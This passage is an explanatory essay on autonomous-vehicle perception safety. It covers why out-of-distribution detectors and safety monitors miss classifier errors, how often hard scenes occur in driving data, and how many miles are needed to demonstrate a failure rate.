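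A detector's results depend heavily on the network that supplies its features. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares twelve methods on Swin-T, a small vision transformer. The best method missed 41.9 percent of the images in NINCO and 70.0 percent in SSB-hard, while plain confidence missed 61.2 and 80.9 percent. ASH missed about 94 percent in OpenImage-O, barely better than raising alarms at random. But *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and a version of ASH performed best on OpenImage-O. A carmaker that changes its network therefore has to test its detector again.

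Even the best pairing in the NINCO tests performed very unevenly across categories. It missed 98 percent of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, usually because the classifier labeled them as sea lions, and 91 percent of those of cat-faced spiders. People might struggle with those categories too, but the pairing also missed 84 percent of doughnuts, which the classifier labeled as bagels, and 73 percent of chicken quesadillas, which it labeled as burritos. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this detector with one built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and found that the second rarely did better in categories where the first missed a large share of the images.

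Some detectors fail even on inputs far simpler than NINCO's difficult photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested them on plain black, white and grey images, like those a blocked or broken camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted every image as familiar, while the network's plain confidence score flagged them all. Three of the best methods on natural photographs (ViM, Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it) each failed several of these synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. An engineer who chose a detector by its NINCO score alone could therefore end up with one that accepts blank images.

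### Sensitivity to appearance

The 65 percent in the last row of the table is surprising, since those images came from ImageNet itself. The reason may be that detectors respond more to how an image looks than to what is in it, as work by Yang and colleagues suggests.

They built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two. They took images from ImageNet-21K so that the unfamiliar images had been collected in the same way as the familiar ones. They removed every category that contained a known category or was contained in one. They also removed all living things, because the labels for animals and plants overlap inconsistently. Then they spent 20 hours choosing 637 categories that a person can tell apart from the known ones, and six more removing mislabelled images.

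The comparison measured the chance that a detector gives a random familiar image a more normal score than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50 percent for a useless detector. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's, the tested version of ASH beat plain confidence by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM lost its advantage, ASH did slightly worse than plain confidence, and no method beat plain confidence by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress had come from detecting that the images were from a different source.

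Further tests support this reading. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier had recognised with almost complete certainty, and the classifier still recognised it with 98 percent confidence. ViM had rated the photograph more normal than 99 percent of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but only 62 percent afterwards. When they paired sketches of known objects with photographs of unknown ones, ViM gave the sketch the more anomalous score in about 68 percent of pairs. Some detectors separated blurred images from ordinary ones even when the network had random weights and had learned no categories.

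Detectors get little of this help on Fi-ImageNet-1k, because its images come from the same collection as the familiar photographs and differ mainly in what they show. A similar problem could arise on the road, where footage of an unusual object, filmed in good light by a car's normal camera, would look much like the training data except for the object.

### Unfamiliar images and misread images

An ImageNet-A photograph shows a known object, such as a school bus or a dragonfly, that the classifier gets wrong. On a benchmark for detecting unknown objects, an alarm on that photograph would count as a false alarm. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives a similar example from the road, an overturned truck. Calling it an "unfamiliar object" misdescribes the problem, because a truck detector should recognise it.

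Rejecting low-confidence predictions catches some of these errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a threshold of 38 percent confidence accepted 95 percent of familiar images, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A threshold near that would flag the ImageNet-A garter snake that a network classified as a stone wall with 32 percent confidence, but not the stingray it classified as a volcano with 88 percent confidence.

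In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and they argue that safety monitors should be tested on detecting inputs outside it. This definition is exact, whereas whether an image is unfamiliar is often a matter of opinion. When the researchers brightened a set of small photographs by a factor of two, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. If those images count as unfamiliar, a perfect unfamiliarity detector would reject about four correct answers for every error it caught.

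To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector. They knew which images came from the familiar test set, so they could flag every other image and none of the familiar ones. They tested it with two networks on 27 test sets: nine with unknown objects, nine with altered images of known objects and nine with deliberate attacks. In most of the tests with unknown objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors. It missed more in the tests with altered images and attacks.

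The 7 percent depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. The network with 93.7 percent accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If testers add 10,000 images of unknown objects, the network must get them all wrong, and the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors and misses 6 percent. If they add only 100, it catches 100 of 730 and misses 86 percent. Benchmarks typically contain many unknown objects, so their scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a system that mostly encounters known ones.

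Real detectors also rank differently on the two tasks. Guérin and colleagues compared six of them across 54 combinations of network and test set, and concluded that results on unfamiliar images did not reliably predict which detector catches errors. When Yang and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the classifier was wrong, plain confidence beat all eight newer methods on every set they tried. On ImageNet-OOD, plain confidence scored 86.9 percent and Max-Logit 84.1, although Max-Logit had been slightly better at the original task.

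They traced the reversal to the familiar images. Max-Logit ranked the unknown objects almost exactly as confidence did, but it gave more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. This raises its score on a benchmark for unknown objects, where the detector is supposed to accept every familiar image. In a car it is worse, because the detector is less likely to flag those errors.

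Engineers normally fit a detector to all of the classifier's training images, including the few that the classifier still gets wrong after training. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving those few out raised the share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, on average, with almost no change in false alarms. The gain is small but consistent, and it shows a drawback of building a detector around familiarity alone, since such a detector learns to accept some images that the classifier gets wrong.

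### Why the failures coincide

If a classifier and a detector each failed on 0.6 percent of inputs, and their failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.0036 percent, or about one input in 28,000. Engineers made the same calculation for software in the 1970s and 1980s, when they hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why the calculation is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others for almost any team, so even versions written in isolation tend to fail on the same ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the result to versions developed by different methods, and their model also applies to a classifier and its detector.

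For an input x, let c(x) be the probability that the classifier errs, and d(x) the probability that the detector would stay silent if the label were wrong. These are probabilities over the different versions that the same development process could have produced, for example from different training runs. Assume for now that on any one input the two failures are independent. Then the probability of a miss on x is c(x) × d(x), and the overall rate is the average of that product over the operating distribution:

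miss rate = average of c(x) × d(x)

The covariance of two quantities is defined as the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives

miss rate = (average of c) × (average of d) + covariance of c and d

The first term is the independent estimate. The second, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for the classifier also tend to be hard for the detector. In Eckhardt and Lee's case, the two versions come from the same process, so c and d are the same function. The covariance is then a variance, which is never negative, so the independent estimate is either right or too low. In Littlewood and Miller's case, the covariance can be negative, which would make the pair fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

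Now let 1 percent of inputs be hard. On those, the classifier and the detector each fail half the time, and on the rest each fails 0.1 percent of the time. The average failure rate of each is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

or about 0.6 percent. The rate at which both fail is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, which is about 70 times the independent estimate. Dividing 0.0025 by 0.00599 shows that the detector misses about 42 percent of the classifier's errors. Its diagnostic coverage is 58 percent, just under the 60 percent of the low band.

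Ordinary fault injection would not reveal this. If someone attached wrong labels to randomly chosen inputs, this detector would catch 99.4 percent of the errors, enough for the high band. But more than four fifths of the real errors fall on the hard 1 percent of inputs, where the detector catches only half of them.

The averages alone cannot distinguish this case from much better or worse ones. In each row below, the classifier and the detector both fail on 0.6 percent of inputs:

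| Relation between the two sets of failures | Share of the classifier's errors missed |
|---|---|
| Each has its own hard 1 percent, with no overlap | 0.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.6% |
| Same hard 1 percent, independent on each input | 42% |
| Same hard 1 percent, and there they fail on the same half | 83% |

The last row drops the assumption that the detector and the classifier fail independently on any one input. That assumption is reasonable for programs written by separate teams, but not for a detector that reads the classifier's own output. A confidence detector flags an input exactly when the classifier's confidence is low, so it misses every confident error. For such detectors the formula needs a third term, the average covariance between the two failures on individual inputs, which can raise the miss rate above what shared difficulty alone would produce.

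The detector studies do not directly report how large the covariance is in practice, but their results suggest it is positive. ImageNet-A photographs also fool networks that were not used to select them, and two detectors built on different networks did poorly on the same NINCO categories. This is evidence of shared difficulty among classifiers and among detectors. Tests that record the classifier's errors and the detector's alarms on the same images come closer to measuring the covariance.

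### Detectors that share the classifier's features

The fur seals suggest how a detector that shares features with the classifier can miss the classifier's errors. A detector based on feature distance can separate a fur seal from a sea lion only if the network represents them differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on the larger set of categories, which includes fur seals, labelled 92 percent of the photographs correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart. But training a classifier with only a "sea lion" category does little to preserve the difference, and if the last layer discards it, no detector that uses only that layer can recover it.

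A detector can work well even when it relies on the classifier. Plain confidence depends entirely on the classifier's output, yet it was the best detector of errors in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A network often carries some sign of its own uncertainty, but some errors leave no such sign, including the confident mistakes on natural adversarial examples.

An experiment by Dario and colleagues compares a detector that shares features with two that do not. Their task was to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection model. They trained and tested it on synthetic images and counted a result as wrong if the model missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box inaccurately. On 2,212 test images it was wrong 20.2 percent of the time. They added three monitors:

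- A position monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within the normal approach.
- An image monitor checked brightness, saturation and two measures of detail against the training images.
- A feature monitor checked whether the model's internal values for each predicted box lay within the ranges seen for correct detections.

They reported the results with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). When all errors count equally, safety gain is the share of all images on which a monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct answer. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so dividing safety gain by that rate gives diagnostic coverage, the share of errors the monitor catches.

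| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together, the three missed 52 percent of errors, close to the 49 percent expected if they had missed errors independently. But this is less impressive given the right-hand column, where the position and image monitors rejected correct answers almost as often as errors. On these images they were not much better than random alarms, which would also miss errors independently. Only the feature monitor's alarms were clearly related to the model's errors, and it still missed four fifths of those errors.

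As the noise added to the images rose from mild to severe, the model's error rate went from 32 to 82 percent, while the share of those errors that the feature monitor caught fell from 12 to 6 percent. At the severe level, the monitor also rejected 46 percent of the correct answers, so a correct answer was more likely than an error to trigger an alarm. One likely reason for the missed errors is that the monitor examines only the boxes that the model draws. If noise prevents the model from finding the runway, there is no box to examine and the monitor raises no alarm.

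Here a single disturbance made both the model and its check fail, but not every disturbance did. When Dario and colleagues brightened the images instead, the share of errors that the feature monitor caught rose from 23 to 34 percent as the brightening increased.

### Detectors with independent information

The image monitor, which does not use the model's features, caught every error at all three noise levels, but it did so by rejecting practically every image, even at the mild level, where the model was still right 68 percent of the time. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 percent of the errors, about the same as the feature monitor. This blur apparently affects the four image statistics less than it affects the model.

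The position monitor comes closest to a detector with its own sensors. Dario and colleagues assumed that an aircraft would supply the data from instruments such as satellite navigation, but their experiment took the values from the records attached to each image. Because the monitor used these values rather than the pixels, noise and blur could not affect it, and it could not detect them. It can warn that the aircraft has left the conditions the model was built for, but it cannot detect whether the model has found the runway.

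A separate sensor lowers the covariance only if it observes the thing the classifier might get wrong. A laser scanner measures distance without recognising objects, so it could detect an obstacle that a camera classifier missed entirely. It would help much less if the classifier labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle. Catching that error would often require another neural network, whose hard inputs may overlap with the first network's. The experiments here did not measure that overlap, because they did not test a working laser scanner or radar alongside a camera.

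## How often hard inputs occur in ordinary data

ImageNet-A and Natural Adversarial Objects show that ordinary photographs can fool a classifier, but a machine might never encounter one that does. A curator who searches a huge pool of images and keeps only the failures is selecting inputs as an attacker would. Lau and colleagues note that an attacker could use unmodified photographs with little effort. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, similarly criticize most tests that search for a vehicle's failures for finding a limited number of corner cases without providing an accident rate.

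The objection is right that the scores don't show how often a classifier fails in use. But the curators chose from unaltered photographs that other people had already taken for their own reasons, so the fraction they kept is a rough measure of how often hard images occur. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop-sign recognition is less than 100 percent accurate, so a car will misread some ordinary signs with no attacker involved. That argument requires no search, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

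### What each filter step removed

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues give the counts for one category, dragonflies:

| Step | Photographs left | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| Keep those that fool the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| Limit each confusion to 15 photographs | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Select by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

Only the filter in the second row measures the classifier. Its 11 percent is close to the usual error rate of about 10 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these categories, so the dragonflies were not exceptionally hard. The limit on repeated confusions then removes genuine errors that are too common, which keeps the test set varied but makes it a poor guide to how often errors occur. The last step depended on the students' time, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more images.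 If that means 300 more, about 0.5 percent of the download was usable, and the true share is higher because they discarded repeated confusions.

The 11 percent figure is too high for a different reason. Users supplied the labels, and some are wrong. Many web photographs also show objects from several categories, so a classifier may be marked wrong for naming something that is in the picture. The choice of pool matters too, because if the team had searched ImageNet's original test set, some categories would have had no photographs left after the first filter.

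For Natural Adversarial Objects, Lau and colleagues started with about 1.9 million images. The model made at least one confident error on 43,860 of them (2.3 percent), and human checkers confirmed 7,934 (0.42 percent of the original images). The checkers rejected about four in five candidates, partly because the original annotations were incomplete. If a photograph shows a horse and a pig but the annotators boxed only the horse, a model that correctly finds the pig appears to have made an error.

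Other choices lowered the count. The checkers discarded blurred and partly hidden objects, which a car still has to handle. Lau and colleagues also left out objects that the model missed entirely, because such errors are common in crowded scenes. The 0.42 percent therefore excludes what may be the worst error for a car, missing a pedestrian.

Both counts also depend on old models. The best recent encoder gets only 7.4 percent of ImageNet-A wrong, so a rate based on ResNet-50's errors could be more than ten times too high for that encoder, not counting images that the encoder gets wrong and ResNet-50 gets right.

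### Errors on photographs that nobody filtered

A more direct way to estimate frequency is to run a strong model on an ordinary test set and examine every error. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) with a three-billion-parameter vision transformer. They used the part of ImageNet's validation set for which experts had listed every acceptable label, because roughly one image in five has more than one.

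The model made 676 apparent mistakes, on 3.7 percent of the images. A panel of five reviewed them and found that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was wrong. Of the 378 real mistakes, the panel rated 40.7 percent as "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the categories. That is about 154 images, or 0.8 percent of all the images.

This is the best evidence against the objection, because nobody had filtered these photographs for difficulty, and the model still made a glaring error on about one in 120. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 major mistakes that several leading models shared, about one image in 300, so some of these errors would probably remain if the model were changed. They counted errors regardless of the model's confidence, so a detector based on confidence might have caught some of them.

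### From photographs to driving video

An error rate per photograph can't be applied directly to a car's camera. At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.42 percent would mean about 150 errors an hour. Liu and Feng cite California's 2021 figures, in which the best self-driving cars had about one disengagement, a switch out of automated driving, per 50,000 miles. Disengagements are much rarer partly because errors come in runs of consecutive frames and most are harmless.

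*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters whether errors occur in consecutive frames. If a car overlooks an object in 500 of 1,000 frames, the error rate is 50 percent whether the car had one long lapse or 100 lapses of five frames each, but the long lapse is far more dangerous.

Oboril and colleagues also tested an object-detection model on 1.4 hours of laser-scanner recordings, a total of 25,200 frames. The model normally finds about 90 percent of objects, but it missed something that could have led to a crash with serious injuries only three times, even on the worst-case assumption that the vehicle ahead was standing still and the car was travelling at the speed limit. Those three misses lasted 17 frames in total, or 0.07 percent of the recording, which is a rate of about 12 frames or two events an hour. This was a research model with a single sensor,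 and they expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, found a similar gap between errors and hazards in ordinary camera images. Their results imply that a standard object-detection model missed at least one object in more than 40 percent of images, but missed a car in the zone where it would be a hazard in only about 0.5 percent.

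Even those errors would rarely cause a crash on their own. In the system described, a tracking program keeps track of each object until nine frames in a row fail, and a crash takes five more failed frames. At ten frames a second, the error has to last 1.4 seconds. Fourteen errors in a row would practically never happen if each frame had an independent 0.5 percent chance of error, but in real video an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. Studies of separate photographs cannot show how long such errors last.

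### Rare scenes in driving logs

Companies and researchers also search their driving recordings for unusual scenes, and some publish how much driving they searched. The clearest figures come from the robotaxi company Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6,391,012 miles of its logs for situations such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept 30 percent of that. Waymo gives the resulting frequency of these scenes as less than 0.03 percent of driving.

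In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched ONCE, a collection of a million driving scenes from China, for unusual objects that were in the car's path or about to enter it. An object could be of an unusual kind or an unusual example of a common kind. An automatic filter removed about 90 percent of the scenes, and people checked the rest and kept 1,057, or 0.1 percent of the collection.

A looser definition of a hard input gives much higher figures. For *Impromptu VLA*, Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept about 80,000 of two million clips, choosing those with unclear road edges, temporary traffic rules, unusual moving obstacles or difficult road conditions such as glare and heavy rain.

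| Search | Pool | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Waymo logs | 6.4 million miles | 0.03% |
| CODA, ONCE | 1 million scenes | 0.1% |
| Chi and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | 320,000 clips | 0.8% |
| Chi and colleagues, ONCE | 800,000 clips | 2.3% |
| Chi and colleagues, nuScenes | 40,000 clips | 28% |

The two searches of ONCE found rates of hard scenes that differ by a factor of more than 20, although they used the same recordings. Much of that difference comes from how they defined a hard scene. The choice of data pool matters as much, since Chi and colleagues used one definition throughout and still found rates from 0.8 to 28 percent.

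Some definitions are too loose to be useful here. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) treats all night driving as rare because 88 percent of its scenes are from daytime. The pool can also be a problem. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 difficult clips from a pool of just over 100,000 that engineers had already filtered. They warn that the mix of difficulty in their set does not reflect "the natural frequency of events in routine driving".

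The two figures also use different units. ONCE has two scenes per second, so one scene in a thousand is one every eight minutes on average, though several may show the same object. Waymo's figure is a share of miles. If a typical scene lasts 20 seconds at 30 miles an hour, it covers a sixth of a mile, so 0.03 percent of miles is about one scene every 500 miles, or about 17 hours of driving. The percentages differ by a factor of three, but the implied times between scenes differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of that gap probably comes from what each team counted, since traffic cones, barriers and similar objects make up most of CODA.

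### Rare scenes and model errors

A rare scene isn't necessarily one that the classifier gets wrong. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, keep the two apart by writing a model's average risk as a sum over kinds of scene:

average risk = sum of (frequency of each kind × average error on that kind)

The share of dangerous errors that occur in rare scenes depends on the error rates in both rare and ordinary scenes, as well as on how common rare scenes are. Suppose that 0.03 percent of scenes are rare, and that a classifier makes a dangerous error in 10 percent of those and in 0.01 percent of ordinary ones. Rare scenes with dangerous errors then make up 0.003 percent of all scenes, and ordinary scenes with dangerous errors make up about 0.01 percent. More than three quarters of the dangerous errors therefore occur in ordinary scenes, which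 a search for unusual events would not select. If the error rate in ordinary scenes were 0.001 percent, three quarters of the dangerous errors would occur in rare scenes.

Waymo's figure has this limitation because its team chose scenes by what was happening in them, not by whether a classifier failed. CODA comes closer to measuring both rarity and error. Its automatic filter dropped any object that an existing object-detection model recognised as a common type, so the remaining objects partly reflect that model's failures. Other models trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8 percent on these objects, mostly because they had no category for more than 90 percent of them.

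### The plausible range

The evidence suggests that models up to about 2022 made glaring errors on 0.1 to 1 percent of ordinary web photographs, and the best current models probably make fewer. Unusual road scenes make up 0.03 to 0.1 percent of driving under the stricter definitions. A single research model made dangerous errors in 0.07 to 0.5 percent of driving frames. None of these figures depends on an attacker, so the objection is wrong insofar as it claims that such inputs have to be sought out.

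The objection still applies to using any of these figures as the error rate of a deployed car. The earlier worked case started from one error per 100,000 hours, which would be one in 3.6 billion images. The lowest of the per-frame error rates is more than a million times higher. Better models, additional sensors and tracking over time would all reduce that rate, but these studies don't measure their combined effect.

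The weakest step is from a hard scene to a miss, which also requires that the detector raise no alarm. Neither the searches of driving logs nor the counts of errors on photographs tested detectors. Salvi and colleagues ran detectors on ordinary driving images, but their experiment shows how little can be learned from such data. After they excluded the conditions in which the model was known to be unreliable, about 2,300 test images remained, and only about ten of them contained a hazardous error. Their own detector, which checked weather, lighting and image quality, caught none of these errors. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85 percent, but raised unnecessary alarms on 77 percent of all images.

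With ten errors, catching one more changes the measured coverage by ten percentage points. Collecting 1,000 hazardous errors at the same rate would take about 200,000 labelled images, or about 20 million if the classifier made a hundredth as many errors.

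## What a larger fleet encounters

The searches of driving logs measured how often unusual scenes occur per mile. Whether a fleet will meet a particular scene also depends on how much it drives. A large commercial fleet can routinely meet a condition that a test programme using the same software on the same roads would probably never find.

### Expected encounters

For a condition that arises with a fixed frequency per mile,

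expected encounters = exposure × frequency

The frequency has to come from data. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes counting how often each category of scenario occurs in recordings made under the conditions the vehicle is designed for. If the encounters are independent of each other,

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected encounters)

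where e is about 2.718 and the exponential term is the chance of meeting none.

If a condition occurs once per 100 million miles, 100 test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year have about a 5 percent chance of encountering it in a year, because together they cover 5 million miles. Over ten years, the chance rises to 39 percent. A million privately owned cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 10 billion miles and encounter the condition about 100 times a year.

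Today's robotaxi fleets fall between these two cases. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis have passed 10 million miles, but notes that the figure may include supervised driving.

| Fleet | Miles | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
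| 100 test cars, one year | 5 million | 0.05 | 5% |
| Tesla robotaxis, total to December 2026 | 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| Waymo, total to June 2026 | 271 million | 2.7 | 93% |
| A million cars, one year | 10 billion | 100 | practically 100% |

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company figure quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, its cars would meet the condition about every six months. The company plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). If mileage per car stayed the same, the interval would shrink to about five weeks.

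The risk per mile is the same in all four rows, so a passenger is no worse off in the larger fleet. But every car in the fleet runs the same classifier and detector. If the condition reliably causes a miss in one car, it will cause a miss in nearly all of the 100 encounters.

### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

Developers hope to find such conditions in testing and fix them before the fleet grows. Their success depends on how many different conditions there are. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, showed this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) by comparing what a billion miles of testing would achieve in two imagined worlds. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles.

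In one scenario, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times during the test, and the chance that at least one never appears is below 1 percent. The developers may then be able to fix them all.

In the other world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and they cover only about 1 percent of all kinds. After the developers fix every surprise found in the test, the car meets one every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

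The 100,000-kind world is a simple model of a heavy tail, in which many kinds of event are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of the total. Real roads presumably mix common and rare kinds, so testing would bring quick improvement while the common kinds disappear and very slow improvement after that.

This would be a problem for the process in ISO 21448, which relies on finding triggering conditions and reducing the risk from each. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than any developer can afford. Koopman's abstract for *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that vehicles will need a way to detect when they are facing a surprise. However, developers can't test such a detector on kinds of surprise that nobody has seen.

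### Counting the surprises seen only once

Developers can tell which world they are in by counting the kinds of surprise that turned up exactly once in the test. The total number of surprises doesn't help, because it is about 1,000 in both worlds. The count of kinds seen once is the basis of the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

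Suppose a kind of surprise occurs with frequency f per mile and the testers drive T miles. The chance that they never see it is e^(−fT), and the chance that they see it exactly once is fT × e^(−fT). Adding up over all kinds gives

rate of surprises from unseen kinds = sum of f × e^(−fT)

expected number of kinds seen exactly once = sum of fT × e^(−fT)

The second sum is T times the first. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the exposure therefore estimates the rate at which new kinds will appear:

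rate of new surprises ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ exposure

The testers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is. Applied to Koopman's two worlds, the formula gives these expected values:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in 100 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 37 | about 100 |
| Estimated rate of new kinds | 1 per 2.7 million miles | 1 per million miles |
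| Surprises in 1 billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | practically none | 990 |
| Estimated rate of new kinds | practically zero | 1 per 1.01 million miles |

After a billion miles, the estimate in the right-hand column matches Koopman's figure for the rate that remains after all the fixes. The difference between the worlds is already clear after 100 million miles.

A developer may instead want to know that the test has included every kind above a certain frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios this takes at a chosen confidence level. By similar reasoning, a 95 percent chance of encountering every kind would take about 760 million miles in the 100-kind world and about 1.45 trillion miles in the other.

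All these calculations require someone to decide when two surprises are of the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses Good–Turing reasoning to estimate the share of a machine-learning system's operation that falls in states with too few examples in the data. The estimate depends heavily on how finely those states are divided. In a public set of recordings from body-worn motion sensors, dividing by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the operation fell in states with fewer than five examples.

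Pal and colleagues found the same 95 percent in records of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take this as evidence that the method is general. A simpler explanation is that any small sample looks sparse when it is divided finely enough. For a car, "animal on the road" could count as one kind of surprise or thousands. For Koopman's argument, two surprises should count as one kind if a single fix would remove both.

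### What failure-free driving can prove

Developers could avoid the problem of kinds altogether by measuring how far the cars drive without a serious failure. If the chance of a failure is F on each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below F, the developers need enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

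To show with 95 percent confidence that failures occur less than once per million miles, a fleet has to drive 3 million miles without a failure, according to the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. That estimate would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

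Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025). He asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it starts. Using 100,000 cars to gather the evidence would expose the public to the risk being assessed.

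Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but the formula holds only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes during those miles. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the environment "potentially invalidates previous experience". Chambers goes further and says that changing one line of code or one neural-network parameter does so. That is too strict, because a small change may leave nearly all of a car's behaviour the same. But retraining a classifier changes which images it gets wrong, and nobody can list those changes in advance.

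If Waymo replaced its software every four weeks and counted only the miles driven by the current version, each version would accumulate about 16 million miles. Driving those miles without a failure would show a failure rate below one per 5 million miles, whereas 271 million failure-free miles on a single version would show a rate below one per 90 million. The bound that the evidence supports is between these two, depending on how much each update changes. Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that fails even under this ideal assumption is certainly too optimistic.

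Evidence gathered before the driving starts can reduce the mileage needed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a Bayesian calculation for the same target. If the assessor can justify starting with 90 percent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million.

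According to Bishop and colleagues, a safety monitor may make a car safer, but it doesn't reduce the driving needed to demonstrate that safety, because the monitor's effectiveness can't be estimated separately from the particular car it monitors.

Rapid growth also makes it harder to predict a fleet's risk from its past driving. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving for which the risk of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. Mishap-free driving extends the horizon, but a growing fleet covers that distance sooner. EVMagz reported that Waymo's total was 96 million miles in June 2025, which means that the company drove about 175 million in the following year, nearly twice its previous total. Its past driving was therefore a small sample from which to predict that year.

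### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from even after a fleet has recorded them, because a neural network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" for cases where the important events are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them. They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which data become sparse because a situation has so many variables.

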